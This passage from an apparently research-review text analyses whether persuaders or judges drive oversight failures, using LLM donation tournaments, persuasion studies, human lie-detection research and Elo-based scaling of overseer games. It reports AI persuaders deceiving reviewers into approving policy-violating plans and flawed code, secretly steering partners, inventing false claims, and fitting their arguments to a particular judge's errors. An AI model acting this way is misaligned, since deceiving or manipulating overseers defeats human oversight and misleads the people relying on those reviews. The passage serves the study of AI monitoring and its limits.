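A fully crossed experiment requires a new conversation for every pair of persuader and judge. Recording a persuader's output once and replaying the transcript to many judges requires fewer conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn tests, calls an evaluation static if the conversation is fixed in advance, and interactive if each turn can affect what comes later. Elasky and colleagues used replay when they kept their consultancy transcripts and changed the judge.

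Replay isolates the judge's decision very well. All judges see the same words, so differences in their verdicts can't come from the persuader arguing better to one judge than to another. Replay can also compare persuaders if there are several transcripts from each. With only one transcript from each, a persuader's strength can't be separated from the strength of that transcript.

But with a frozen transcript, the persuader can't answer the new judge's objections, and the judge can't ask questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives some idea of how much this may matter. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's political opinions by 41 percent more than a 200-word message it wrote in advance, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. That comes to roughly 10 points of opinion change instead of 7. Some of the gain may come from length, since a conversation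 can contain far more than 200 words.

Replaying an argument from a transcript can also change how the judge responds to it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, all but one of the models adopted a counterargument more often when a user raised it in conversation than when they compared the two positions as neutral judges. A test that uses transcripts could therefore underestimate how often a model gives way to a live user.

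Live games include all of this but mix it together. A judge that asks sharp questions may expose the flaw in a wrong answer, so a judge's main effect combines how well it questions with how well it decides. The matchup effect likewise combines the persuader's adaptation to the judge with the judge's particular susceptibility to that persuader's style.

An experimenter could separate some of these effects by recording live games between every persuader-judge pair and then replaying every transcript to every judge. Suppose judge 1 fails more often on transcripts of its own games with persuader 1 than on transcripts of persuader 1's games with the other judges. That would suggest that persuader 1 adapted to judge 1, but it wouldn't prove it, because judge 1 would also be reading its own earlier replies. Models can react strongly to their own replies, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the court cases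 used by Suttle and Lillis.

### What a dozen agents can show

The variance components above treat persuaders and judges as random effects, that is, as a sample from a larger population. The alternative is to treat them as fixed, so that the results apply only to the agents in the experiment. A developer who has to choose between three available judges needs fixed effects, and the table's −30, 0 and +30 answer the question directly. Random effects are for predicting how much next year's judges will differ. (What would happen if someone replaced or retrained a judge is a further question, which a share of variance doesn't settle alone.)

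Choosing to treat a factor as random or fixed can make the same data look more or less reliable. In Kishore's simulated example, reliability with four prompts and three models was 0.93 with the models treated as random and 0.98 with them fixed. The higher figure is legitimate, but it applies only to those three models' judgments of the writing.

One experiment can contain both fixed and random effects. Hackenburg and colleagues treated the type of persuader, such as AI or professional canvasser, as fixed because they wanted to compare those types, and they treated individual persuaders and listeners as random. Such a model doesn't require every persuader to meet every listener, but people must appear in more than one conversation. In the fourth experiment, each listener took part only once, and the researchers left out the listener effect.

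Random effects require a sample that resembles the population, but samples of language models seldom do. Researchers test the models they can get, often including several from the same company. Anand found that five openly available judges disagreed about twice as much between model families as within them. Testing twelve judges from three companies may therefore provide much less information than testing twelve independent ones.

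Estimates from a small sample are very uncertain, even if the sample is perfectly random. In the three-by-three table, the judges' mean square is 36 times the persuaders'. With three agents on each side and normally distributed effects, the ratio would have to exceed 39 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. So although judges account for 97 percent of the variance in the table, this doesn't quite rule out that judges and persuaders in general vary equally. Even with twelve agents measured precisely, the 95 percent interval for their variance runs from about half the estimate to nearly three times it.

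Researchers often calculate intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on new samples drawn with replacement from the data. The interval reflects variation only in what they resample. Sadab and colleagues resample pairs and hold their fifteen agents fixed, so their intervals describe that group of agents, as they acknowledge. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,000 complaints, which two language models rewrote in the style of 36 personas. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47 percent of the within-complaint variance in an AI system's decisions, and the persona for under 2 percent. The bootstrap resampled complaints, so the intervals show how these shares might change with other complaints, but not with a third rewriting model.

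Resampling the agents themselves addresses the wider question but works badly when there are very few. With three persuaders, one resample in nine consists of the same persuader three times and so shows no variance between persuaders. With twelve, the resampled variance is still about 8 percent too low on average, and in a round robin an agent drawn twice would have to play itself. A parametric bootstrap, which Anand uses, simulates new agents from the fitted model. This avoids duplicates, but it assumes that new agents would follow the same distribution as the old ones, and a dozen agents are too few to test that assumption properly.

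## Tournaments between language models

Sadab and colleagues ran a donation game as a tournament, in the most direct attempt so far to separate a persuader's strength from its target's susceptibility. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games, and every agent met every other as both requester and holder. The researchers told the requester to raise money for a cause, and said it could use emotional appeals, urgency and logical argument, but not threats, coercion or deception. They told the holder that it had won $100 in a lottery and could donate or invest if that seemed reasonable, but should prioritise keeping as much as possible. Each side had up to ten turns, and only the holder could see its balance. Grok 4.1 Fast, which also competed, read every reply from a holder and recorded any sum the holder had committed.

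Holders gave away nothing in 47 percent of games and everything in 11 percent. Their average losses ranged from zero, for Grok 4.1 Fast, to 83.5 percent of the money, for a copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had fine-tuned on persuasive dialogues. Requesters differed much less, taking between 9.1 and 31.9 percent on average. The 9.1 percent is misleadingly low because that requester's connection failed on the first turn in half of its games, and the researchers scored those games as zero. In the other half it took about 18 percent.

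| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Holder | 46.7% |
| Requester | 2.1% |
| Matchup | 3.0% |
| Type of appeal | 0.1% |
| Differences between games of the same pair | 48.2% |

The holder's share of the variance is 23 times the requester's, but variance exaggerates the gap because it squares differences. The standard deviation was about 22 points for holders and about 5 for requesters. Even if the whole matchup effect were added to the requester's share, the holder's would still be nine times as large. Almost half the variance is noise, since the same two agents could finish one game at $0 and another far higher. The holder's identity is the best single predictor of the outcome, but it leaves about half the variance unexplained, so the title *Receiver Decides* slightly overstates the result.

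### Removing the extreme agents

A few unusual holders could account for much of this result. Three (Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2) gave away less than 2 percent on average, and two of the fifteen agents were models the researchers had fine-tuned, which were unusually easy to persuade. Sadab and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without them.

| Agents included | Games | Holder | Requester |
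|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 1,049 | 46.7% | 2.1% |
| Without the three most resistant holders | 839 | 41.4% | 3.1% |
| Without the two fine-tuned agents | 779 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Without either group | 599 | 22.3% | 4.3% |
| Models with downloadable weights only | 280 | 36.6% | 4.4% |

The fine-tuned agents affect the result most, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B alone accounts for just over half of the squared differences between the holders' average losses. Including it is defensible because a company might well train a sales assistant in the same way. But 29 against 2 percent is probably the fairest figure for models as their developers release them. The split of 22 against 4 percent also leaves out three ordinary models because they resisted too well, so it is more a stress test than an estimate. The ratio between the two shares in that split is about 5, with a 95 percent interval from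 1.4 to 8.9.

### Changing the appeal

The requesters' small share might only mean that all fifteen wrote similar messages. To check, the researchers had requesters raise money for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group of people in a humanitarian crisis in the other half. (Some psychologists have found that people give more to a single identified victim, although a large replication did not.)

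Requesters named a person in 80 percent of their turns when raising money for an individual and in 44 percent when raising it for a group, but they raised similar shares of the money, 19.8 percent for an individual and 22.0 percent for a group. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, or about $6.50 a game, but could not rule out effects of 0.15 standard deviations.

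This was a narrow change, however. By their own labels, requesters spent 36 percent of their turns on thanks and rapport and less than 1 percent on logical argument, so the tournament hardly tested argument. Explicit requests for a dollar amount and urgent language were among the message features associated with larger gifts, even after accounting for both agents' identities. But the giving may have led to the requests, because games in which the holder starts giving last longer and so contain more requests. Sadab and colleagues accept that a more varied or better optimised set of requesters could explain a larger share of the variance.

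### Other studies that cross persuaders and targets

The game comes from *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026), an earlier tournament in which eight models played 280 games, five for each pairing of requester and holder. Average losses ranged from 4 percent for GPT-5.2 to 37 percent for Mixtral 8x7B, an older and weaker model. Average takings ranged from 11 percent to 28 percent, and DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest.

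Sakhawat and Sadab did not divide the variance between holders and requesters, but they published the average result for every pair, which allows a rough division by the method of moments. The standard deviation is about 10 points across holders and about 4 across requesters, so the holders' variance component is roughly six times the requesters'. This is close to the ratio of 5 in the later tournament when its extreme agents are excluded.

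They also report that every model was better at resisting than at persuading, with Elo ratings averaging 216 points higher as holder than as requester. This gap reflects the game more than the models, since it would appear even if all eight models were identical. By the Elo formula, it corresponds to requesters taking 22 percent of the money, which is about what they took.

*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) found the same pattern before these tournaments. It paired eight models with one another as persuaders and targets, and each pair discussed 100 moral dilemmas in four-turn conversations. The persuader argued for whichever action the target had not chosen. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B reversed their decisions in almost half the cases, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. The paper concluded that susceptibility varied far more than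 the ability to persuade.

None of these reversals counts as an oversight failure, because the dilemmas had no agreed answer. The measures also counted any change in the target's choices, so a model that answers hard dilemmas inconsistently would look persuadable even if the persuader had no effect on it. When Huang and colleagues tested one strong persuader on Claude 3 Haiku using dilemmas with a clearer answer, Haiku's probability of choosing an action changed by an average of 0.06, down from 0.49 on the harder dilemmas.

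Questions with right answers produced a similar result. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) paired ten versions of seven models, some of which were tested both with and without a reasoning mode. The target model first answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then read a message from the persuader arguing for a wrong answer. Weaker targets switched more often, whichever model wrote the message, and using a stronger persuader made little difference. However, the right answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, so a model that tended to choose A would seem resistant to persuasion.

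In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the persuader's messages. Messages without the persuader's reasoning succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, and adding the reasoning raised this to 65.8 percent. Meaningless padding of the same length worked nearly as well, at 62.3 percent, and repeating the conclusion over and over worked best, at 70.9 percent. So persuaders can differ greatly in effect when their messages differ enough, even in ways unrelated to the quality of the argument.

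Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, automated this kind of test. Their framework runs multi-turn conversations between a persuader and a target, and scores models on their effectiveness at persuading and their susceptibility to persuasion.

### Where persuaders differed more

The main exception is *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which is also the closest of these studies to oversight. In three of its five settings, the target is a reviewer with a written policy, and the persuader tries to get approval for something the reviewer should reject: a plan that breaks data-protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a scientific report that departs from its registered plan. In the other two, the agents are peers. They negotiate a meeting time in one and share a research project in the other, where the persuader secretly tries to steer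 its partner in an unproductive direction.

Each setting paired six persuaders with three targets, except the research project, which had eight persuaders. Smith and colleagues compared these runs with runs in which they did not instruct the first agent to persuade. Across the three reviews, the instruction raised approval by an average of 19 points. Smith and colleagues published the increase for each persuader-target pair, so the method of moments also works here. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

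| Study and task | Persuaders | Targets | Matchups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadab and colleagues, donations | 5 | 22 | 6 |
| Sakhawat and Sadab, donations | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Smith and colleagues, data-protection review | 9 | 16 | 13 |
| Smith and colleagues, code review | 12 | 2 | 13 |
| Smith and colleagues, report review | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Smith and colleagues, meeting time | 0 | 26 | 14 |
| Smith and colleagues, shared research | 19 | 8 | 11 |

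(The zeros replace negative estimates. Except in the first row, the matchup column includes noise. The figures for meeting times use a score from 0 to 100 for how well the persuader's side did.)

Persuaders varied more than targets in three of Smith and colleagues' settings, including two of the three reviews, and targets varied more in two. In code review, Claude Opus 4.6 raised approval by 48 points on average and Grok 4.20 by 5, while the averages for the three targets were all between 23 and 34. In the research project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redirected its partner far more often than most other persuaders.

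The large target effect for meeting times comes mostly from how Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained. It tended to offer a compromise, which persuaders often turned down, and many of these negotiations ended without a meeting. The persuader then scored zero, which makes Claude Sonnet 4.6 look highly resistant as a target, although failing to agree was worse for both sides.

These estimates are rough, especially for the targets, because three models are too few to measure a spread. The researchers chose those models partly because they engaged with the scenarios consistently, which may have excluded the most erratic ones. Some of the spread among persuaders probably comes from how freely they invented facts. The persuasion instructions forbade this, but 57 percent of the review transcripts contained a false claim. The reviewers also had more chances to give in than in the comparison runs, which ended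 at the first decision.

Even so, the results make it hard to generalize from the donation games. Reviewing code against a policy resembles AI oversight much more than guarding lottery winnings does, and in that setting the choice of persuader mattered more.

### Are strong persuaders hard to persuade?

The studies disagree about whether the best persuaders also resist persuasion best.

| Study | Relation between persuading and resisting | Models |
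|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and Sadab | Weakly positive (rank correlation 0.33) | 8 |
| Sadab and colleagues | Near zero (correlation 0.14) | 15 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reasoning raises both | 7, some in two modes |

Eight models are too few to establish Sakhawat and Sadab's conclusion that persuading and resisting are largely independent abilities. With so few models, the rank correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, and the ordinary correlation, which uses the ratings' values instead of their ranks, is 0.63. The positive relation also depends on two models, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen3 Next, which did badly in both roles. Among the other six, the correlation is about −0.4.

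The later tournament had more agents, but differences between requesters explained only 2 percent of the variance, far below Kenny's 10 percent threshold for correlating the two roles. Requesters differed too little in persuasive strength for it to correlate with anything.

Sadab and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between the average amount agents took and the average amount they kept. Correcting for the lack of games between agents and themselves changes this to about −0.15. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

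The opposite relation, in which stronger persuaders are also easier to persuade, is clearer in individual models. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the stronger requesters in the donation tournament but gave away 30 percent of its own money. Grok 4.1 Fast was one of the weaker requesters and gave away nothing. The same contrast appeared in *Jagged Judges*, where Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded other companies' models more often than Grok 4.1 Reasoning did and changed its own verdicts far more readily. The agreement between such different tasks suggests that these profiles are partly stable, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

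Other models' persuasiveness and resistance to persuasion vary between settings, which a single score for either ability would hide. In the data-protection review, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the weakest of Smith and colleagues' six persuaders and the most resistant of the three targets. In the research project, it was the strongest of eight persuaders, but its partners redirected it about as often as they redirected GPT-5.4 mini, a much weaker persuader.

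Zhao and colleagues propose that reasoning strengthens both persuasion and resistance to it, a pattern they call "Persuasion Duality". Their results support this for resistance, since targets that reasoned before answering accepted wrong answers less often, by 3 to 10 points depending on what the persuader sent. When persuaders reasoned in private, the effects on persuasion were mixed, from a loss of 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a gain of 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. The large gains came from showing the reasoning to the target, and padding achieved most of the same effect. Reasoning itself may therefore improve resistance, while the gains in persuasion may come mainly from longer messages.

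Much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from which models they tested. When a sample ranges from old, weak models to new, strong ones, the more capable models can do better as both persuader and judge, which produces a positive correlation between the two. Among models of similar ability, training for one role may not help with the other. The choice of measure also matters, because refusing to give money, keeping a correct answer and rejecting faulty code are different kinds of resistance.

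### What could produce the gap

In both donation tournaments, holders were instructed to protect their money, so the differences between them may partly reflect how firmly each model follows instructions. Under the same instruction, holders in the later tournament refused the opening request in 27 to 100 percent of games, depending on the model, and those that refused more often tended to lose less overall (rank correlation −0.73). Sadab and colleagues did not test a neutral instruction, such as to give whatever seems reasonable, and they acknowledge that it could shrink the holders' share.

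An instruction to keep money can't explain the results on moral dilemmas or multiple-choice questions, where targets also varied more and had no money to protect. Following instructions is also relevant to oversight, because a reviewer normally has a policy to apply, and abandoning it under pressure is the kind of susceptibility that matters. However, a different or vaguer policy might change which targets look strong.

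Floor effects are a limited concern. Holders that never give anything hide differences in persuasive strength, because every requester gets zero from them, but removing the three most resistant holders raised the requesters' share only from 2.1 to 3.1 percent. In the earlier tournament, only GPT-5.2 kept nearly everything, and the holders' component was still about six times the requesters'. Many games between the remaining agents also ended at zero, so floor effects probably still hide some differences between requesters.

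The requesters' small share in the tournament seems to be mainly due to their similarity. They received the same prompt, relied heavily on rapport and were told not to deceive. When Smith and colleagues instructed persuaders to deceive, approval in the three reviews rose by 31 points instead of 19. Training can also make a requester stronger, and Sadab and colleagues reported a 24-point gain from it. The tournament result therefore applies to fairly similar models making polite appeals, and an attacker has no reason to stay within those limits.

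When ordinary models receive the same simple prompt and ask for money or argue about a dilemma or a quiz question, targets seem to differ more in how easily they are persuaded than persuaders differ in how well they persuade. This pattern appears in four studies with different models, although the two donation tournaments share a game and an author. For reviewers who check work against a policy, there is less evidence, and it is mixed. In two of the three reviews, the effect of the specific pairing of persuader and reviewer is at least as large as the main effect of either one.

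## Human liars and lie detectors

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how much the sender and the judge each contribute to failed judgments. In a typical lie-detection experiment, senders make true and false statements, and judges say which are which. The sender corresponds to the persuader, and a judge believing a lie corresponds to an oversight failure. The parallel is loose because senders usually don't argue for their statements, and judges seldom have anything to check them against.

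*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids. The judges were right 54 percent of the time. They recognised 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies. These rates give a d′ of about 0.2, which is very poor discrimination, and a c of about −0.2, a mild lean towards belief.

Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) note in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* that average accuracy in detecting lies stays only a little above chance whatever the stakes, the judges' expertise or the amount of contact between judge and speaker. Nearly every result more than a few points from this average comes from an experiment with few judgments.

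### How much judges differ

Even if judges average 54 percent, a few could be excellent and many poor. Their raw scores can't settle this, because luck has a large effect on them. The median experiment in the 2006 analysis had about 42 judges, who each gave 16 verdicts. If all 42 had a long-run accuracy of exactly 54 percent, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and there would be a better than even chance that at least one judge got 13 (81 percent) or more right.

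In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo estimated how much the scores in 247 samples would vary through random error alone and removed that variation. The remaining standard deviation in judges' ability was less than one percentage point. According to Levine and colleagues, the figure for senders was about seven times as large.

*It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) reports a coefficient alpha for each of the four quantities in the meta-analysis. Alpha measures how consistent a score is, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency.

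| Quantity | What it measures | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ability | Share of statements the judge classifies correctly | 0.13 |
| Judge credulity | Share of statements the judge believes, true or false | 0.43 |
| Sender detectability | Share of judges who classify the sender correctly | 0.67 |
| Sender credibility | Share of judges who believe the sender, lying or not | 0.75 |

The table somewhat understates the alphas for judges relative to those for senders, because alpha rises with the number of verdicts, and a sender's score typically averages about 42 verdicts while a judge's averages only 16. With 42 verdicts per judge, the alpha for ability would be about 0.28, still very low, but the alpha for credulity would be about 0.66, almost the same as for sender detectability. This rough calculation, based on typical study sizes, suggests that judges differ little in how well they detect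 lies but considerably in how readily they believe senders.

Two published comments disputed the analysis. One was by Maureen O'Sullivan, who had argued in an earlier exchange that expert lie detectors exist. There is some evidence for such experts. Law and colleagues cite above-chance results for members of the US Secret Service, some law enforcement agents and clinical psychologists, although other researchers attribute these results to statistical artefacts. In an experiment with statements by paroled felons, two correctional officers scored over 80 percent in one assessment and 90 percent in the next, which is hard to attribute to chance.

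But a few experts would barely change the spread of scores in the population. If one person in a thousand scored 85 percent and everyone else scored 54, the standard deviation would be only about 1 point. So O'Sullivan could be right that experts exist even if Bond and DePaulo are right that it hardly matters which ordinary person does the judging.

The other comment, Pigott and Wu's (2008) *Methodological issues in meta-analyzing standard deviations*, concerned how Bond and DePaulo had combined standard deviations across studies. When the true differences are small, a slight error in estimating the variance due to luck could hide a real difference or create a false one. With 16 verdicts per judge, luck alone produces a variance of about 155 squared percentage points, and a true standard deviation of 1 percentage point adds only 1.

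Bond and DePaulo answered both comments in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008) and kept to their conclusion. Another of their results supports it and doesn't depend on pooling standard deviations. Judges who were better at recognising truths were not better at recognising lies (the correlation was −0.09), though they should have been if some judges were simply more able. However, noisy scores pull any correlation towards zero, so an experiment with far more verdicts per judge is a better check.

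### Fifty people judging one another

Levine and colleagues reanalysed the largest experiment they knew of that crossed senders with judges. Fifty people each answered eight short questions about things like their favourite holiday destination or their parents' occupations, and lied in about half their answers. Everyone then judged the other 49 people's answers. After the researchers removed cases where a judge already knew the truth, 19,348 verdicts remained, or nearly 390 per judge.

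| Outcome | Average | Standard deviation, judges | Standard deviation, senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 55% | 3 points | 8 points |
| Believed | 63% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Lies believed | 58% | about 9 points | about 11 points |

With this many verdicts, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in accuracy. The judges' standard deviation was 3 points, only slightly more, so their real differences in accuracy must have been very small, as Bond and DePaulo had concluded.

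However, judges differed in how readily they believed statements, and this variation was as large as the variation among senders. Accuracy scores don't reflect it because half the statements are true. A judge who believes every statement, including every lie, scores 50 percent, the same as a judge who believes none.

The last row of the table is calculated from the other two. When half the statements are false, the share of lies believed equals the share of statements believed, minus accuracy, plus 50 points. The standard deviations also depend on the assumption that credulity and ability vary independently between judges, and credibility and detectability between senders. On that assumption, judges and senders contribute almost equally to whether lies are believed, the failure that matters most for oversight, even though senders seem far more important when the outcome is accuracy.

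An earlier round-robin study, from 2016, also found that senders generally varied more than judges. Its results didn't support the idea that good liars are also good lie detectors, which fits the weak or uncertain relation between persuading and resisting persuasion in the language-model tournaments. The results also suggested that one participant was an unusually transparent liar.

*A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) mentions the possibility that a few such liars might account for all of judges' above-chance accuracy. If every judge saw through one liar in six and guessed at random about all other statements, accuracy would be 54 percent. In that case, we could learn almost nothing from the average about how judges fare against a typical liar.

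### Good liars or good lies

A sender who fools most judges may be a good liar or may have told one good lie. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* (Volz, Reinhard and Müller, 2023) separated these possibilities with more than 45,000 judgments of several messages from each sender. The messages were videos from the *Miami University Deception Detection Database* (Lloyd, Deska and colleagues, 2017), in which 80 people each made four statements. They spoke truthfully about someone they liked and someone they disliked, then pretended to dislike someone they liked and to like someone they disliked.

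*Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?* (Young, 2023) describes an experiment in which almost 3,000 participants each watched 16 videos of 16 different speakers. Different participants saw different statements by the same speaker, so the researchers could compare how often each of the speaker's four statements fooled people. If all four had fooled people equally often, the likely reason would have been the speaker, but if only one had fooled people, the likely reason would have been that statement.

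Volz and colleagues found that differences between messages accounted for 21 percent of the variance in whether a verdict was right, while differences between judges accounted for less than 0.01 percent. Senders made no reliable difference, so they rejected the claim that accuracy depends on who is speaking.

Most of the messages' share, 16.8 of the 21 percentage points, came from whether the message was true. Judges believed about 71 percent of truths and 69 percent of lies, so they were right about most truths but only 31 percent of lies. Their tendency to believe messages caused this gap by making nearly every truth easy to judge and nearly every lie hard. Because most judges shared this bias, it created little difference between them and appears in the analysis as a difference between true and false messages.

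Senders can also differ in ways that accuracy does not measure. Suppose a sender looks so sincere that 85 percent of judges believe whatever the sender says. Judges are then right about 85 percent of that sender's truths and 15 percent of the lies, or 50 percent overall, the same as for a sender whom half the judges believe. Volz and colleagues found that how easily judges recognised lies and truths varied within senders, which is consistent with this. According to Young, however, the general tendency to believe some senders more than others was very small.

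The remaining 4 percent or so of the variance came from other peculiarities of the messages. That sounds negligible, but single verdicts are very noisy, and 4 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points in how often judges got a message right. Its effect on a comparison of senders depends on how many messages each sender contributes:

observed variance between senders = V(sender) + V(message)/*n*

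Here *n* is the number of messages per sender, and the formula leaves out luck in the verdicts. If senders were identical and messages differed by 10 points, senders would appear to differ by 10 points in an experiment with one message each, by 5 points with four messages each, and by 2 points with 25.

In the first of two studies, Law and colleagues tested whether judges would differ more when they couldn't understand the words. They had 126 English speakers judge 12 recordings by 12 German speakers and found that the judges did not differ more. They concluded that the deceiver matters more than the judge, but the study used only one recording per speaker, so the recording could equally have been the deciding factor.

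In the round robin of fifty people, each sender gave eight answers. If those answers varied as much as the Miami messages, the standard deviation between senders would be about 3.5 points even if all senders were equally easy to read. The observed figure was 8 points, so some senders probably were easier to read than others. The Miami speakers were all young adults, many of them psychology students, and may have been too similar to show this difference. The finding that senders don't matter is therefore less secure than the warning about single messages.

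The same problem arises when researchers replay a single transcript from each language model. Adding judges won't help, because they all read the same transcripts. The donation tournament by Sadab and colleagues avoids this problem because each requester wrote new messages in dozens of games.

Having few senders causes a related problem even when each provides many messages. Given the 8-point standard deviation from the round robin, average accuracy in an experiment with two senders would vary by nearly 6 points depending on which two took part. Sampling 50 judges adds less than half a point. The usual mistake is to generalize to all senders without allowing for chance in which ones were chosen, which Zloteanu and Vuorre call the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

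Their remedy is a signal detection model that treats both judges and senders as samples. With the same d′ and c as for model judges, its basic form is

z(probability of belief) = −c + d′/2 for a truth

z(probability of belief) = −c − d′/2 for a lie

Each judge and each sender can then shift both c and d′. A judge's effect on c corresponds to credulity, and their effect on d′ to ability. A sender's effect on c corresponds to credibility, and their effect on d′ to detectability. Adding a term for each message would separate the sender's effects from those of the particular message.

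### Why models and people seem to differ

In the donation tournament, differences between holders accounted for 47 percent of the variance, and differences between requesters accounted for 2 percent. Lie-detection research seems to show the opposite, since judges hardly differ in accuracy and most studies find that senders differ more.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. The donation tournament measured how much a holder gave away, and other studies of models counted changed verdicts. These outcomes resemble belief more than accuracy, because a holder who gives in to every request loses everything, whereas a judge who believes every statement is still right 50 percent of the time. When Volz and colleagues analysed belief instead of accuracy, the share of variance due to judges rose from almost nothing to 12 percent, making judges the main source of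 variance, as in the tournaments.

This is strong evidence, since the people and the videos were the same and only the outcome changed. The 12 percent also corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 15 points in how often judges believed what they heard, fairly close to the 22 points for holders in the donation tournament. But the outcome can't explain everything, because judges in the round robin varied only about as much as senders in belief, while holders varied more than four times as much as requesters.

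People may also be more alike as judges than language models are. The tournaments included old and new models and two that the researchers had fine-tuned to be persuasive, and the holders' share fell from 47 to 22 percent without the most extreme agents. A sample of students is unlikely to vary in that way. Still, the small differences in people's ability to detect lies are weak evidence that people are alike in general, because even very different judges will score close to 50 percent when a brief video contains almost no usable clues. Law and colleagues cite research in which analyzing the content of statements raised accuracy to 71 percent, so people with and without such a method would differ a good deal. People can also differ greatly on other tasks, such as assessing the quality of scientific papers. None of these experiments tested people and models against the same persuaders, which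 a fair comparison would require.

The judges' and holders' instructions also differed, since lie-detection judges have to say whether a statement is true and the holders had to protect their money. That may have made holders differ more from one another, but neither Volz and colleagues nor Sadab and colleagues varied the instructions they gave the receiving side.

Bond and DePaulo found in 2006 that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so a sender's incentives affect the average result. But incentives don't seem to change whether senders or judges vary more. According to Law and colleagues, the pattern in the 2008 meta-analysis was the same whether or not senders had a prize to win. It was also the same whether or not sender and judge had interacted, which counts against the idea that judges would have differed more in ability if they could have talked to the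 sender, as the holders could.

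## Capability gaps and failures specific to a pair

In two of the three reviews that Smith and colleagues studied, the pairing of persuader and judge mattered at least as much as either party alone. A failure might depend on the pairing for two different reasons. The persuader may be more able than the judge, in which case it would probably beat any judge of that level. Or it may have learned the errors of one judge, and another judge of the same ability might catch it easily.

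If only ability matters, one rating for each persuader and one for each judge are enough to predict how every pair will do. These ratings can't predict how a persuader fitted to one judge will do. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model against judge 1 and another against judge 2, then shows both copies' wrong answers to both judges. The table gives invented rates at which each judge accepts each copy's wrong answers.

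| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained against judge 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Copy trained against judge 2 | 30% | 70% |

Each copy succeeds 50 percent of the time on average, and each judge fails 50 percent of the time. The copies would therefore get equal ratings, as would the judges, and the ratings would predict 50 percent for every pair. All four predictions are wrong by 20 points because the variation comes entirely from how copies and judges are paired, with no main effect of either.

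### A rating for each role

Engels and colleagues rated models on games between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat oversight. Each model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each, because a model may be good at deceiving and poor at detecting deception. By the Elo formula, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H is the rating of the overseen system and E_G that of the overseer. If the overseen system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9 percent of the games. A gap of 200 points gives 24 percent and a gap of 800 gives 1 percent.

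Like the earlier logistic model, the formula has no term for matchup effects on the log-odds scale. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that best fitted the win rates of all the pairs. Any difference between a pair's actual win rate and the one its ratings predict is either a matchup effect or noise.

They then asked how these ratings depend on general ability. As a measure of general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They proposed a curve with three parts:

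- E = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

Here g is the model's general rating and E is its rating in one role of one game. Below g₁, the model can't play at all. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of g adds α points to E. Above g₂, the model plays perfectly, so more general ability doesn't raise E. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

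The slope α determines how much a gap in general ability matters. Suppose an overseer wins half its games, and then a system with 400 more points of general ability replaces its opponent. If the slope for the overseen role is 0.5, the new system's rating in that role is 200 points higher and the overseer wins 24 percent of games. The overseer wins 9 percent with a slope of 1, 1 percent with a slope of 2, and still half with a slope of zero. A capability gap therefore has no fixed effect on oversight, even when ratings predict every result.

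The slopes differed a good deal between the four oversight games.

| Game | Overseer's slope | Overseen side's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia: villagers try to identify a hidden opponent | Steeper | Shallower |
| Debate: a judge chooses between two debaters | Positive | Near zero |
| Wargames: a monitor tries to contain an AI system in a simulated story | Positive | Mostly flat |
| Code: an overseer looks for hidden flaws in programs | Shallow | Steep |

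The debate result is encouraging for oversight, and Engels and colleagues suggest that a specialised judge might remain effective against extremely persuasive systems. But the debaters argue against each other, and greater ability presumably improves the case for both the right answer and the wrong one, so the flat slope doesn't show that a judge would be safe with a single able adviser. The result also comes from only 20 questions per dataset, and on BoolQ, one of the four datasets, the judge's rating was mostly flat too.

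In the code game, more capable attackers won more often only because more of their attempts worked. Their working attempts were no more likely to get past the overseer. In the earlier formula for the failure rate, greater capability raised the rate at which attackers produced divergent outputs but not the rate at which the overseer accepted them. A higher win rate can therefore reflect greater competence at the underlying task rather than greater persuasiveness. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found across more than 600 pairs of models that attacks succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker.

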